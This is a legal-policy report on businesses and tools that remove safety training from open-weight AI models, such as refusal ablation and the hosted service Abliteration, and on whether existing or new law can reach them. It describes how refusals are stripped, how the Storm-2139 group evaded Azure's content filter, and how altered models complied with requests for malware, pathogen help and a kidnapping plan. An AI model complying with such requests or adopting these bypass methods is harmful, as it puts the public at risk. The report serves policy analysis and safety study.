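# Legal options against services that strip safety training from open-weight AI models

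## What safety-removal services sell

A removal service is a business or person that takes an AI model anyone can download, alters it so it stops refusing dangerous requests, and supplies the result to others. The trade drew wide attention in late summer 2026, when Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, began selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that is unusually good at hacking. Whether a legislature can prohibit this business without also prohibiting security research or open models depends a good deal on what the seller does and what the customer receives.

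### Open weights and safety training

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, compares them to the knobs and dials on a machine. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers, and customers use those models through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). Other developers, including Meta and the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

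Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) defines an open-source model as one released with its training data and code as well as its weights, so a model with open weights alone does not qualify. Hardly any leading model is open source in the full sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A statute about "open-source AI" could therefore miss most of the models that removal services use.

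Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves most of the information it has learned in place. A model trained on chemistry texts still contains that information after it has learned to decline certain questions. On a closed model, safety training is one safeguard among several. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) explains that Anthropic also screens queries automatically for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut accounts. A downloaded model comes with no such filter and nobody can revoke access to it, so safety training is almost the only protection that comes with the weights.

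### Safety removal

People remove safety training in two ways. Refusal ablation, which practitioners call "abliteration", edits the weights directly to suppress the internal patterns that produce refusals, with no retraining. Safety-removal fine-tuning briefly trains the model further so that it complies with requests it used to refuse. Both differ from jailbreaking in the narrow sense, in which a user words a request to trick an unaltered model. Journalists and politicians often use "jailbroken" for all of these, but a drafter should not, because a jailbreak doesn't change the weights and the next user still gets the same refusals.

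The best public measurement of what refusal ablation does comes from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., September 2026) compared Z.ai's model with a copy that Anthropic's researchers had altered, using three public tests of whether a model turns down dangerous requests. According to Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, the original scored about 90% on all three. The altered copy scored 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, and the researchers found no significant loss of capability. So a seller can offer to remove a model's refusals while leaving its capabilities largely intact.

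Which legal analogies fit will depend on several features of this process. The developer has released the weights to the public, so whoever alters them holds them openly, subject to the licence, and has not broken into anything. Licences vary, and Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3* lists the company's own licence instead of a standard permissive one. The alteration changes how the model answers. It does not remove a lock, because no password or encryption restricted the user's access to the files beforehand.

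Removing safety training is also cheap. The law firm Akerman describes a Financial Times investigation in which a journalist used a free tool to remove it from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, with no specialist hardware. For GLM-5.3, a far larger model, *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removal at about $1,200. Running such a model costs more than altering it. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for the full version and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Even for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) estimates $5,000 to $15,000 of equipment. Much of what customers of a hosted service buy is computing power, which partly explains why they pay for something that others give away.

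Finally, once someone has posted an altered copy and others have downloaded it, neither the original developer nor a court can recall it. WYSU adds that developers of open-weight models do not know how people are using them, so they cannot report misuse as the operator of a closed model can.

### Five types of supply

Supply takes five forms, and they differ most in who keeps control afterwards.

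With hosted access, the seller runs the altered model on servers it controls, and customers send queries to it. The startup Abliteration sells this kind of access through an API and does not offer its modified weights for download, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). The customer never possesses the altered model, and the seller can refuse a query or close an account at any time.

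In alteration to order, a customer names a model, or supplies a copy it has already adapted to its own business, and gets back a version that no longer refuses requests. This is the least documented of the five services, and coverage of Abliteration and its competitors mentions no firm that offers it. A drafter should still provide for it, because it takes the same skills and a seller of hosted models could switch to it quickly under legal pressure.

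A curious person is most likely to come across altered weights that anyone can download. A group called DeAlignAI put an altered GLM-5.3-Flash on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and jyn wrote about it roughly a week after Z.ai released the original. The group says its model refuses nothing on a 320-item version of HarmBench. Someone who posts weights this way typically has no customers in the ordinary sense and cannot control a copy once someone else has downloaded it.

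Free automated tools let users remove a model's safety training themselves. Developers of such tools supply software but no altered model. The Financial Times test used one called Heretic, by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. These tools have removed the need for skill. WYSU reported in May 2026 that stripping a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise, but that this had changed within months.

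The newest form of service is resale. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* gives customers a single connection to altered models hosted by several independent companies, and sends each query to whichever host is available. Its list includes altered versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A router can work without ever handling the model weights. Other resellers could offer someone else's altered model through an app under a new name.

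Because of these differences, a simply worded ban can leave some services out. A ban on distributing altered models would not cover Abliteration, which distributes none, and a ban on altering models would not cover the router.

### The Abliteration launch

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but at first withheld the weights. According to Cornelißen, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and Z.ai wanted to harden it before releasing them. Z.ai released the weights on August 28, and Abliteration began selling its altered version three days later, on August 31.

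The company was founded in 2025 and advertises AI that does not say no. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company says it removes the mechanism behind refusals and leaves the rest of the model alone, so the model keeps its original reasoning and coding ability. This is the company's own claim, but it agrees with what Anthropic measured on its altered copy. Customers can use the model in a web browser or connect their own software to it.

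Accounts of the price differ. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription at that price, while Abliteration's own page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, describes charges based on how much text the model produces, with no monthly fee per user. Perhaps the company sells both ways, or changed its terms. Either way, an individual could afford the service. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) reports that on October 23 the company added a cheaper model, an altered version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which it said was for "product owners and defenders" who need strong hacking ability. Other stated uses are red-teaming (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents.

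Abliteration keeps some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and that they produce no images or video. The company's API page, however, offers models "without content restrictions". The limits are also narrow. When TechCrunch tested the service, the model complied with requests for code to steal passwords saved in the Chrome browser and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen, according to Wright's October article. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises the TechCrunch report, adds that the company offers an optional layer where customers can set their own rules, is working on preventing violence, and has no robust identity checks. The company also promises to retain neither queries nor answers, which will appeal to customers with trade secrets but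 leaves it with few records to give an investigator.

Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, responded to the launch by calling it alarming that "U.S. companies are currently commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". His complaint is about commerce and about American firms and technology, which Congress can regulate even when the model is Chinese. The AI safety expert Andrew Yoon objected to the product itself, likening altered models to "sociopaths" and predicting that people would use them to do harm. A law based on McGuire's complaint would regulate sellers, but Yoon's objection applies equally to altered models that are free to download.

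### Lawful reasons and documented harms

Sellers most often cite security testing as the reason for their services. Abliteration's co-founder, who goes by Devon, told TechCrunch that defenders need to model bad actors to "move as fast as possible", and testers need a tool that will attempt an attack to learn whether it works. SC Media reports that some security firms find altered models valuable for advanced red-teaming, while others would rather fine-tune an existing model for that work. The need is real, but it is less clear that meeting it requires a service open to anyone with a payment card.

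Users commonly complain about over-refusal. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers found that it turned down harmless requests because they touched on cybersecurity or biology. A biology teacher or network administrator has a fair complaint when this happens, but removing nearly every refusal is an excessive fix for a model that refuses somewhat too much.

Research is the strongest reason to draft a prohibition carefully. Anthropic has figures on GLM-5.3 only because its staff removed the model's safety training themselves, and a prohibition that ignored purpose and audience would have covered that work. Privacy does little to justify safety removal, because an unaltered open-weight model also keeps queries on the user's own machine. Vonk points out that a model run locally cannot be taken away, repriced or quietly changed, but this is true of unaltered models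 too.

Most of the public evidence of harm consists of demonstrations. In the Financial Times test, the altered Llama 3.3 calculated lethal doses of biological agents and wrote working malware, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 explained how to disperse chemical agents in enclosed spaces and produced child exploitation content. The child exploitation content is a harm in itself, and the other outputs show what the models produce when a journalist tests them.

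On April 22, 2026, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, held a session on Capitol Hill where members of Congress and students typed requests into uncensored models. Battafarano's *NCITE Leads Congressional Workshop on “Jailbroken” AI Risks* reports that the scenarios involved attacks, explosives and other violence, and that the models gave detailed answers. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got a reply in under three seconds, with suggestions on where to look. Andrew Ogles, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were off the shelf. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) also mentions the briefing. The session plainly impressed the people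 who would vote on a bill, but it is limited evidence because Battafarano, who works for the organiser, does not report whether anyone checked the answers for accuracy or compared them with search engine results.

Attacks that investigators have traced to an altered model are much harder to find. On October 6 Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes on open models, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which had been openly available for more than a month. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that he took this to weaken the case for banning open models. Later that month researchers disclosed grave flaws in software that runs much of the web, including the programming language PHP. Lambert (2026) then reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describing the episode as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to appear.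 Those disclosures concern AI and hacking in general, so they are weak evidence about safety removal. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence too, because nobody monitors a downloaded model and a hosted service may keep no records. Anthropic expects governments and criminals to use models like GLM-5.3 to cause harm, but it sells closed models that compete with open ones. On the narrower point of ability, its view is supported by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had already rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

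It is also hard to blame removal services for any misuse that follows. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques, including refusal ablation, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, so a capable attacker did not need Abliteration. A hosted service adds convenience and computing power for people who could not or would not do the work themselves, and a law against such services would probably reduce misuse mainly among those people.

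### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An altered model can do no more than the model it came from, so the harm it can do depends on how capable open-weight models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is larger in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

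GLM-5.3 is an example of such a lag. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected defenders, because it was skilled at building cyberattacks. They used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By the end of September Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3 could build a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The head start had lasted about five months, and by then an altered GLM-5.3 had been on sale for four weeks.

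## What existing law already reaches

Most of the laws a prosecutor or regulator would try first do not cover Abliteration. Computer-crime law protects systems against intruders, and Abliteration did not break into a computer to get GLM-5.3. It did not train the model either, and the new AI statutes regulate companies that carry out very large training runs. The developer's licence and general consumer law come closer to covering what it does.

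### Licences

A licence sets the terms on which a developer lets others use its weights, and only the developer can enforce it. Z.ai released earlier models such as GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell copies as long as they keep the copyright notice. Z.ai therefore has no claim under that licence against someone who removes GLM-4.5's safety training and sells the result, unless they omit the notice. GLM-5.3 comes under Z.ai's own licence, so any claim against Abliteration depends on whether that licence restricts alteration or hosting.

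Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 gives the developer much stronger grounds to act against a removal service. It requires users to follow an acceptable use policy that forbids them to remove safety measures or help anyone else do so. A service therefore breaches the licence as soon as it removes the model's safety measures, whatever its customers do later. Meta can end the licence, and the service must then delete its copies.

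Meta could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show that the seller had accepted the licence. That is easy if the seller clicked through Meta's download page, but harder if they are reselling an altered copy they found elsewhere. Damages would be small because Meta gives the model away and has lost no sales, so the main remedy worth seeking would be an injunction.

Copyright offers better remedies, including statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement if the owner registered in time. But US copyright protects human authorship and an automated process produces the weights, so it is unsettled whether copyright covers them. Meta would also have to satisfy the test in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft for its users, against the game's terms. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held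 that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term limits what the licence permits and the conduct involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting. Safety removal probably meets the second requirement, because it produces an adapted copy. It is open to argument whether the use policy limits what Meta's licence permits or is only a promise by the user.

Developers have shown little interest in bringing such suits. Akerman reports that when the Financial Times stripped the safety training from Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, Meta declined to comment and pointed to its framework for deciding which models to release, while Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models. The creator of Heretic, the free tool used in that test, counts more than 3,500 altered models made with it and 13 million downloads, so even a determined developer could sue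 only a few of the people responsible. A legislature that relied on licences would also leave any restrictions up to developers, some of whom choose the MIT licence because they want none.

### Computer-crime law and the Storm-2139 case

The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated this as a question of whether a person may enter a given part of a system, so a bad motive does not make permitted entry a crime. The CFAA also punishes unauthorised damage to a computer. Someone who downloads public weights and edits them on their own machine does not enter a system without permission or damage anyone else's. A customer who then uses the model to break into a company's computers does violate the CFAA, but the seller's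 liability depends on the law of aiding and abetting.

The legal position is very different when the model sits behind a login, as Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, through its Azure cloud. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was making prohibited images with its customers' API keys, the strings of characters that identify paying customers. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how the group used the stolen keys. A program called de3u gave users a simple page for typing image requests. It was designed to stop Azure from rewriting prompts that set off the content filter, and it showed users when the filter had rejected a prompt, which helped them work out what would get through. A relay server then attached stolen keys to the requests and passed them to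 Azure as if they came from the real customers.

The group resold this access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities, among other things, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 and named four in February 2025, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Few of the facts behind the complaint's seven claims would be present in an ordinary sale of an altered open-weight model.

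| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Sale of an altered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Entry to Azure with stolen keys | No entry to anyone's system |
| Copyright anti-circumvention law (two claims: the act, and supplying the tools) | Bypassing the key system that guards Azure software | No key or password on the weights |
| False designation of origin (trademark law) | Images carried data naming Microsoft as their source | Usually sold under the seller's own name |
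| Racketeering | A pattern of wire fraud and fraud with access credentials | No stolen credentials |
| Trespass to chattels | A burden on Microsoft's computers | Seller uses its own or rented computers |
| Interference with contracts | Draining the balances of paying customers | No customer of the developer loses anything |

The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of its cases, describes the service as dismantled but mentions no final judgment or damages. For circumvention alone, Microsoft had asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or $500,000 to $6.25 million. Because the named defendants were abroad, the seizure was probably more useful than a judgment would have been.

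Microsoft sued three of the unnamed defendants even though they do not appear to have made any image that broke its rules, because its case rests on how they gained access to its service. Abliteration's product complies with dangerous requests, but it could be made without unauthorized access. The precedent would therefore apply to a removal service only if the service also did something like running its altered models on cloud accounts opened with stolen credentials.

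### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any trade. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Sellers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

Abliteration mainly promises that its model does not refuse, which is largely true. The company is more open to challenge over its claim, quoted by Gizmodo from its website, that the "reasoning, coding, and agentic strength of the base model carry over unchanged". Its *Glossary* refers only to preserving "core model capability".

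*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, July 2026) tested this sort of claim on two other models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, by comparing each original with a copy altered by huihui-ai, a prolific publisher of altered models. Each of the four models played the research director of an investment fund and predicted whether shares would rise or fall, working from the same analysts' briefs and debate transcript. Each made 5,400 predictions, covering 60 Warsaw shares over 18 weeks with five attempts at each, for 21,600 in all. Weekly share price movements are close to random, so a steady difference between an original and its altered copy reflects inclination and not skill. The originals never refused the task, so refusal ablation had no refusals to remove.

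The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered that hypothesis in advance. A second registered hypothesis, about very low confidence, failed. Both altered models used fewer words of doubt than the originals when criticising their own decisions. The altered Gemma used 2.73 per 100 words against the original's 3.68, and the altered Qwen used 1.29 against 3.46. This result is weaker because Fafuła finalised the word list only after the run. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, so a buyer could not have guessed the direction of the change without measuring it.

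These findings help the FTC less than the study's title suggests. Abliteration's promise concerns reasoning, coding and agentic strength, and Fafuła's measurements of ability mostly favour the company. The two Qwen versions followed instructions equally well. The altered Gemma did modestly worse on one measure, the share of answers giving a concrete price or level that would reverse the decision, which fell from 95% to 85%. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 pointed the same way. The company's broader statement that everything else is left alone is easier to attack, but the FTC would have to repeat the experiment on Abliteration's own product, because Fafuła tested only one publisher's alterations, on one task, in Polish. The FTC's testers would also need to be careful, since Fafuła discarded a full set of results for the altered Gemma after finding that an outdated formatting file supplied with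 the copy had garbled the instructions.

The FTC would also have to show that the difference matters to customers. It might matter to a firm that lets the model make decisions, but probably not to someone who wants working malware. Even if the FTC won, the company could remove the claim from its website and keep selling the same model.

Unfairness fits these services better than deception does, because it concerns harm and does not require a false statement. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The injured people need not be the seller's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld liability against a website that let users create cheques on a bank account without properly checking that they had authority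 over it. Fraudsters used the site heavily, at the account owners' expense. A hosted removal service with no robust identity checks somewhat resembles that website.

But the FTC had a long record of actual fraud in *Neovi*, and there is little comparable public evidence about altered models. The agency has also retreated from this kind of case. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, and it obtained a settlement order. It set that order aside in December 2025, saying that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. A future commission could decide otherwise, but a drafter should not count on it.

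### Statutes on advanced AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses much the same thresholds following amendments in 2026. Fine-tuning counts towards the total under SB 53, but a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, that much computing power themselves. A service that removes safety training from someone else's model uses far less. Neither statute requires the original developer to stop other people from altering its weights.

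The European Union's AI Act is more relevant, because someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model can take on the duties of its provider. Those duties include keeping technical documentation, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risk. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission proposed that a modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

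Llama 3.3 shows how far refusal ablation falls below that line. The model has about 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, which is the threshold. The Financial Times journalist needed less than ten minutes on a standard laptop. Even a very fast laptop, running 10^14 operations per second, would perform only 6 × 10^16 in ten minutes, and the threshold is 35 million times higher. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safety training does involve real training, but it also uses very little compute. A run on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 2 × 10^18 operations, a millionth of the threshold.

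Where the modifier cannot find out how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for the most powerful models and a third of 10^23 for others. Removing safety training takes far less than even the lower threshold, so the rule currently leaves out removal services. The Commission chose computing power as a rough sign that a modification has changed a model substantially. That may work for new capabilities, which take a lot of computing power to add, but removing safety training can make a model much more dangerous with almost none. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission could adopt a different criterion for modifications that remove safeguards.

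### The American voluntary review

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Developers would give the government up to 30 days' early access, and a classified test of hacking ability would decide which models qualify (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai). The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing. At a White House meeting on August 4, officials told companies they would not test open-weight models under the framework for now.

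Accounts of the exemption vary. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes it as covering open-weight models made by American companies, while Gizmodo describes it as covering all open-source models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for open models. The White House has kept the text secret, so outsiders cannot check it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says the framework was completed in August. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. The White House and leading AI companies have since released a separate Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is also voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono,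 2026) calls it a path towards self-regulation.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticizes the exemption and attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to excuse them from safety review. The usual objection is that review is pointless when anyone can strip the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. His reply is only partly convincing, because the operator of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off access. A better answer is that reviewers can remove a model's refusals before testing it, as Anthropic did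 with GLM-5.3, and so measure the capabilities a removal service could offer its customers.

Ending the exemption would still not bring removal services under the framework, which asks developers to submit models before release, because Abliteration alters models after they are released. To cover the altered copies, officials would have to treat each one as a new model, and the company would have to submit it voluntarily.

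Export control gives the administration a stronger power. 高 reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. A similar directive to an American removal service would restrict sales to foreign customers but not to Americans. A seller that cannot tell the two apart might have to close. Export control is much less effective against altered weights that anyone can already download, since US export rules generally exempt published software.

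The gaps for a new statute to fill are these:

| Existing tool | Does it reach a removal service? | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | No | The developer has permitted alteration and sale |
| Llama 3.3 licence | Yes, if Meta sues | No public enforcement; doubtful copyright in weights |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Only with unauthorised access to a computer | Altering one's own copy involves none |
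| FTC, deception | Only for false or unsupported claims | An honest seller can continue |
| FTC, unfairness | Possibly | Little evidence of injury so far; the agency has retreated |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Both cover developers that train at very large scale |
| EU modifier guideline | No | It measures computing power, and safety removal needs almost none |
| US voluntary review | No | It binds nobody and reportedly exempts open models |
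| US export controls | Perhaps, for foreign customers | No control over domestic sales or published weights |

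## Defining the prohibited act and its exemptions

A statute that fills these gaps must specify which acts it prohibits, what counts as a safeguard, how much a safeguard must be weakened before the law applies, and who is exempt. A mistake in any of these could make the law cover a hospital's fine-tuning project or miss Abliteration.

### Which acts to prohibit

People take part in safety removal in six main ways, and an anti-trafficking rule would cover only those that involve supply to others.

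| Act | Example | Under an anti-trafficking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a model for oneself | An engineer strips a copy on her own computer | Lawful |
| Altering a model for others | A firm strips a model that a customer sends in | Prohibited |
| Hosting an altered model | Abliteration's API | Prohibited |
| Distributing altered weights | DeAlignAI's free download | Prohibited, unless the rule requires payment |
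| Publishing a tool | Heretic | Depends on the drafting |
| Publishing research | A paper explaining refusal ablation | Lawful |

Section 1201 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, which protects digital locks on films, software and other copyrighted works, is a template for a rule against services that strip safety training. It prohibits supplying the means to break locks that control either access or copying, but it prohibits the act of breaking a lock only when the lock controls access. Someone who breaks a copying lock and then copies unlawfully is already liable for infringement, so a separate offence would add little. Similarly, a person who alters an AI model and uses it to break into a company's network already violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

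Section 1201 makes it unlawful to "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" a prohibited product or service. None of these verbs requires payment, so the same list in an AI statute would cover DeAlignAI. "Offer to the public" would also cover a router that never handles the weights. But a person who strips a model's safety training for her own use has arguably manufactured a prohibited product. A drafter who wants to exempt private alteration should omit "manufacture" and add that sharing a model within one organisation is not supply.

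The main argument for an anti-trafficking rule is that regulators can enforce it. Sellers have to advertise and take payment, while private alteration happens on someone's own computer, where regulators cannot see it without a search. The rule also needs fewer exemptions. For example, it would not have covered Anthropic's researchers, because they altered GLM-5.3 for their own tests.

The main argument against the rule is that it doesn't cover the most dangerous people. A criminal group with a competent engineer can strip GLM-5.3 for about $1,200 without committing an offence under the rule, even if its copy later leaks. A small security firm without such an engineer may still alter models, but it can't pay anyone to do it. Copyright law already has this problem. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups of users from the ban on breaking access locks, but those exemptions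 don't protect anyone who supplies the tools. A farmer may be allowed to break the lock on his tractor's software, for example, even though nobody can lawfully sell him a tool to do it.

An anti-trafficking rule is still the better choice. A ban on private alteration would not stop the criminal group either, and it would turn thousands of hobbyists into offenders. The rule's effect depends on whether it covers tools like Heretic. If Heretic stays lawful, anyone can strip a small model in minutes, and the rule mainly limits access to stripped models too large to run at home. If the rule covers Heretic, it restricts published code, which raises free-speech problems, and only experts will be able to alter their own models. Either way, the rule should exempt papers that explain refusal ablation, but many of them include working code, so the drafter has to specify whether that code counts as a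 tool.

### What counts as a safeguard

Copyright law's definition of an access lock does not fit safety training. Such a lock must ordinarily require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", such as entering a password, before anyone can reach the work. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), thought safety training unlikely to qualify. An almost infinite variety of prompts gets past a model's guardrails, the line between allowed and forbidden content is partly subjective, and ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally erode the training. The definition of a copying lock is a better starting point because it covers a measure that "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits" what people can do with a work, and safety training limits what users can do even though it sometimes fails.

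The drafter should not borrow the condition that circumvention take place "without the authority of the copyright owner". If a model is released under the MIT licence, as GLM-4.5 is, a seller could argue that the developer had authorised the removal of its safety training.

A workable definition would cover training that makes a model, in ordinary use, refuse to help with a listed set of hazards, such as biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems and child sexual abuse material. The list is necessary because developers train models to refuse many other things. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) report in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that the safety training data for Tulu 3, an open model, spans 36 topics. Some of that data teaches the model not to claim personal preferences, and a company should be able to undo that training without legal risk.

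Political censorship is a more serious example. DeepSeek's R1 model refuses many questions about Chinese politics. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that it does so even when users run it on their own machines, so the refusals are in the weights. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove them and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts that had triggered censored answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, reports that the retraining did not reduce reasoning ability.

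A statute that protected every refusal a developer had trained into a model would treat Perplexity as a removal service for retraining a model to remove Chinese censorship, so American law would be protecting that censorship. A statute that protected only refusals on a list of hazards would avoid this, provided that the retraining left those refusals in place. There is some evidence that it did. Rager and colleagues built a program that gets a model to name topics it avoids, then tries several requests on each and counts the topic as refused if the model declines at least half. They found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained model, still refused topics such as human trafficking, harassment and fraud.

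A ban on removing safety training would not cover someone who starts from a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no safety training. Developers such as Meta and Alibaba have often published a base model alongside the chat version. Someone who trains a base model to answer every question ends up with much the same product as Abliteration without removing anything. To cover this, the statute would have to require all open-weight developers to put safeguards on every capable model, which would make it a far bigger law. It is probably better to accept the gap, since a seller who uses it must also do the chat training and can only work with models whose base version is public.

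Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their own models, which follow instructions without refusing, for use in safety tests. This internal use does not count as supply. A developer that sold such a version to the public would be competing with Abliteration, but it might not have removed any safety training, because it could have saved the copy before that training began. The definition could therefore include any version a developer supplies that lacks its main release's refusals of hazardous requests. It should apply only to versions trained to follow instructions, because otherwise it would also prohibit publishing the base model.

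Reducing over-refusal is lawful under a hazard list as long as the model still refuses requests involving the listed hazards. A medical supplier could, for example, train a model to answer questions about overdoses that it wrongly refuses. But the supplier may not be able to limit the change to those questions. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trains models to answer harmless requests they had refused and examines when they also start answering harmful ones.

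Fine-tuning that has nothing to do with refusals can weaken them too. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, including general instructions, programming, school mathematics and medical exam questions. In 84 of the 138 resulting versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. After training on 1,600 general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B responded to a request for help robbing a bank with the start of a plan, but it still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics problems. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after training on the same mathematics dataset, so a company cannot predict the effect on safety even from its choice of data.

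Cao and colleagues also found that every fine-tuned model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, even the models that complied with most of the harmful ones. A repair would therefore not have to teach the distinction again. *RefusalGuard* proposes a method that preserved much more of the safety training with competitive results in mathematics. A legislature might eventually expect commercial fine-tuners to use such methods and test their models. But prohibiting accidental loss of safety training now would expose much of the fine-tuning industry to liability for something it often can't predict.

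### Setting a threshold

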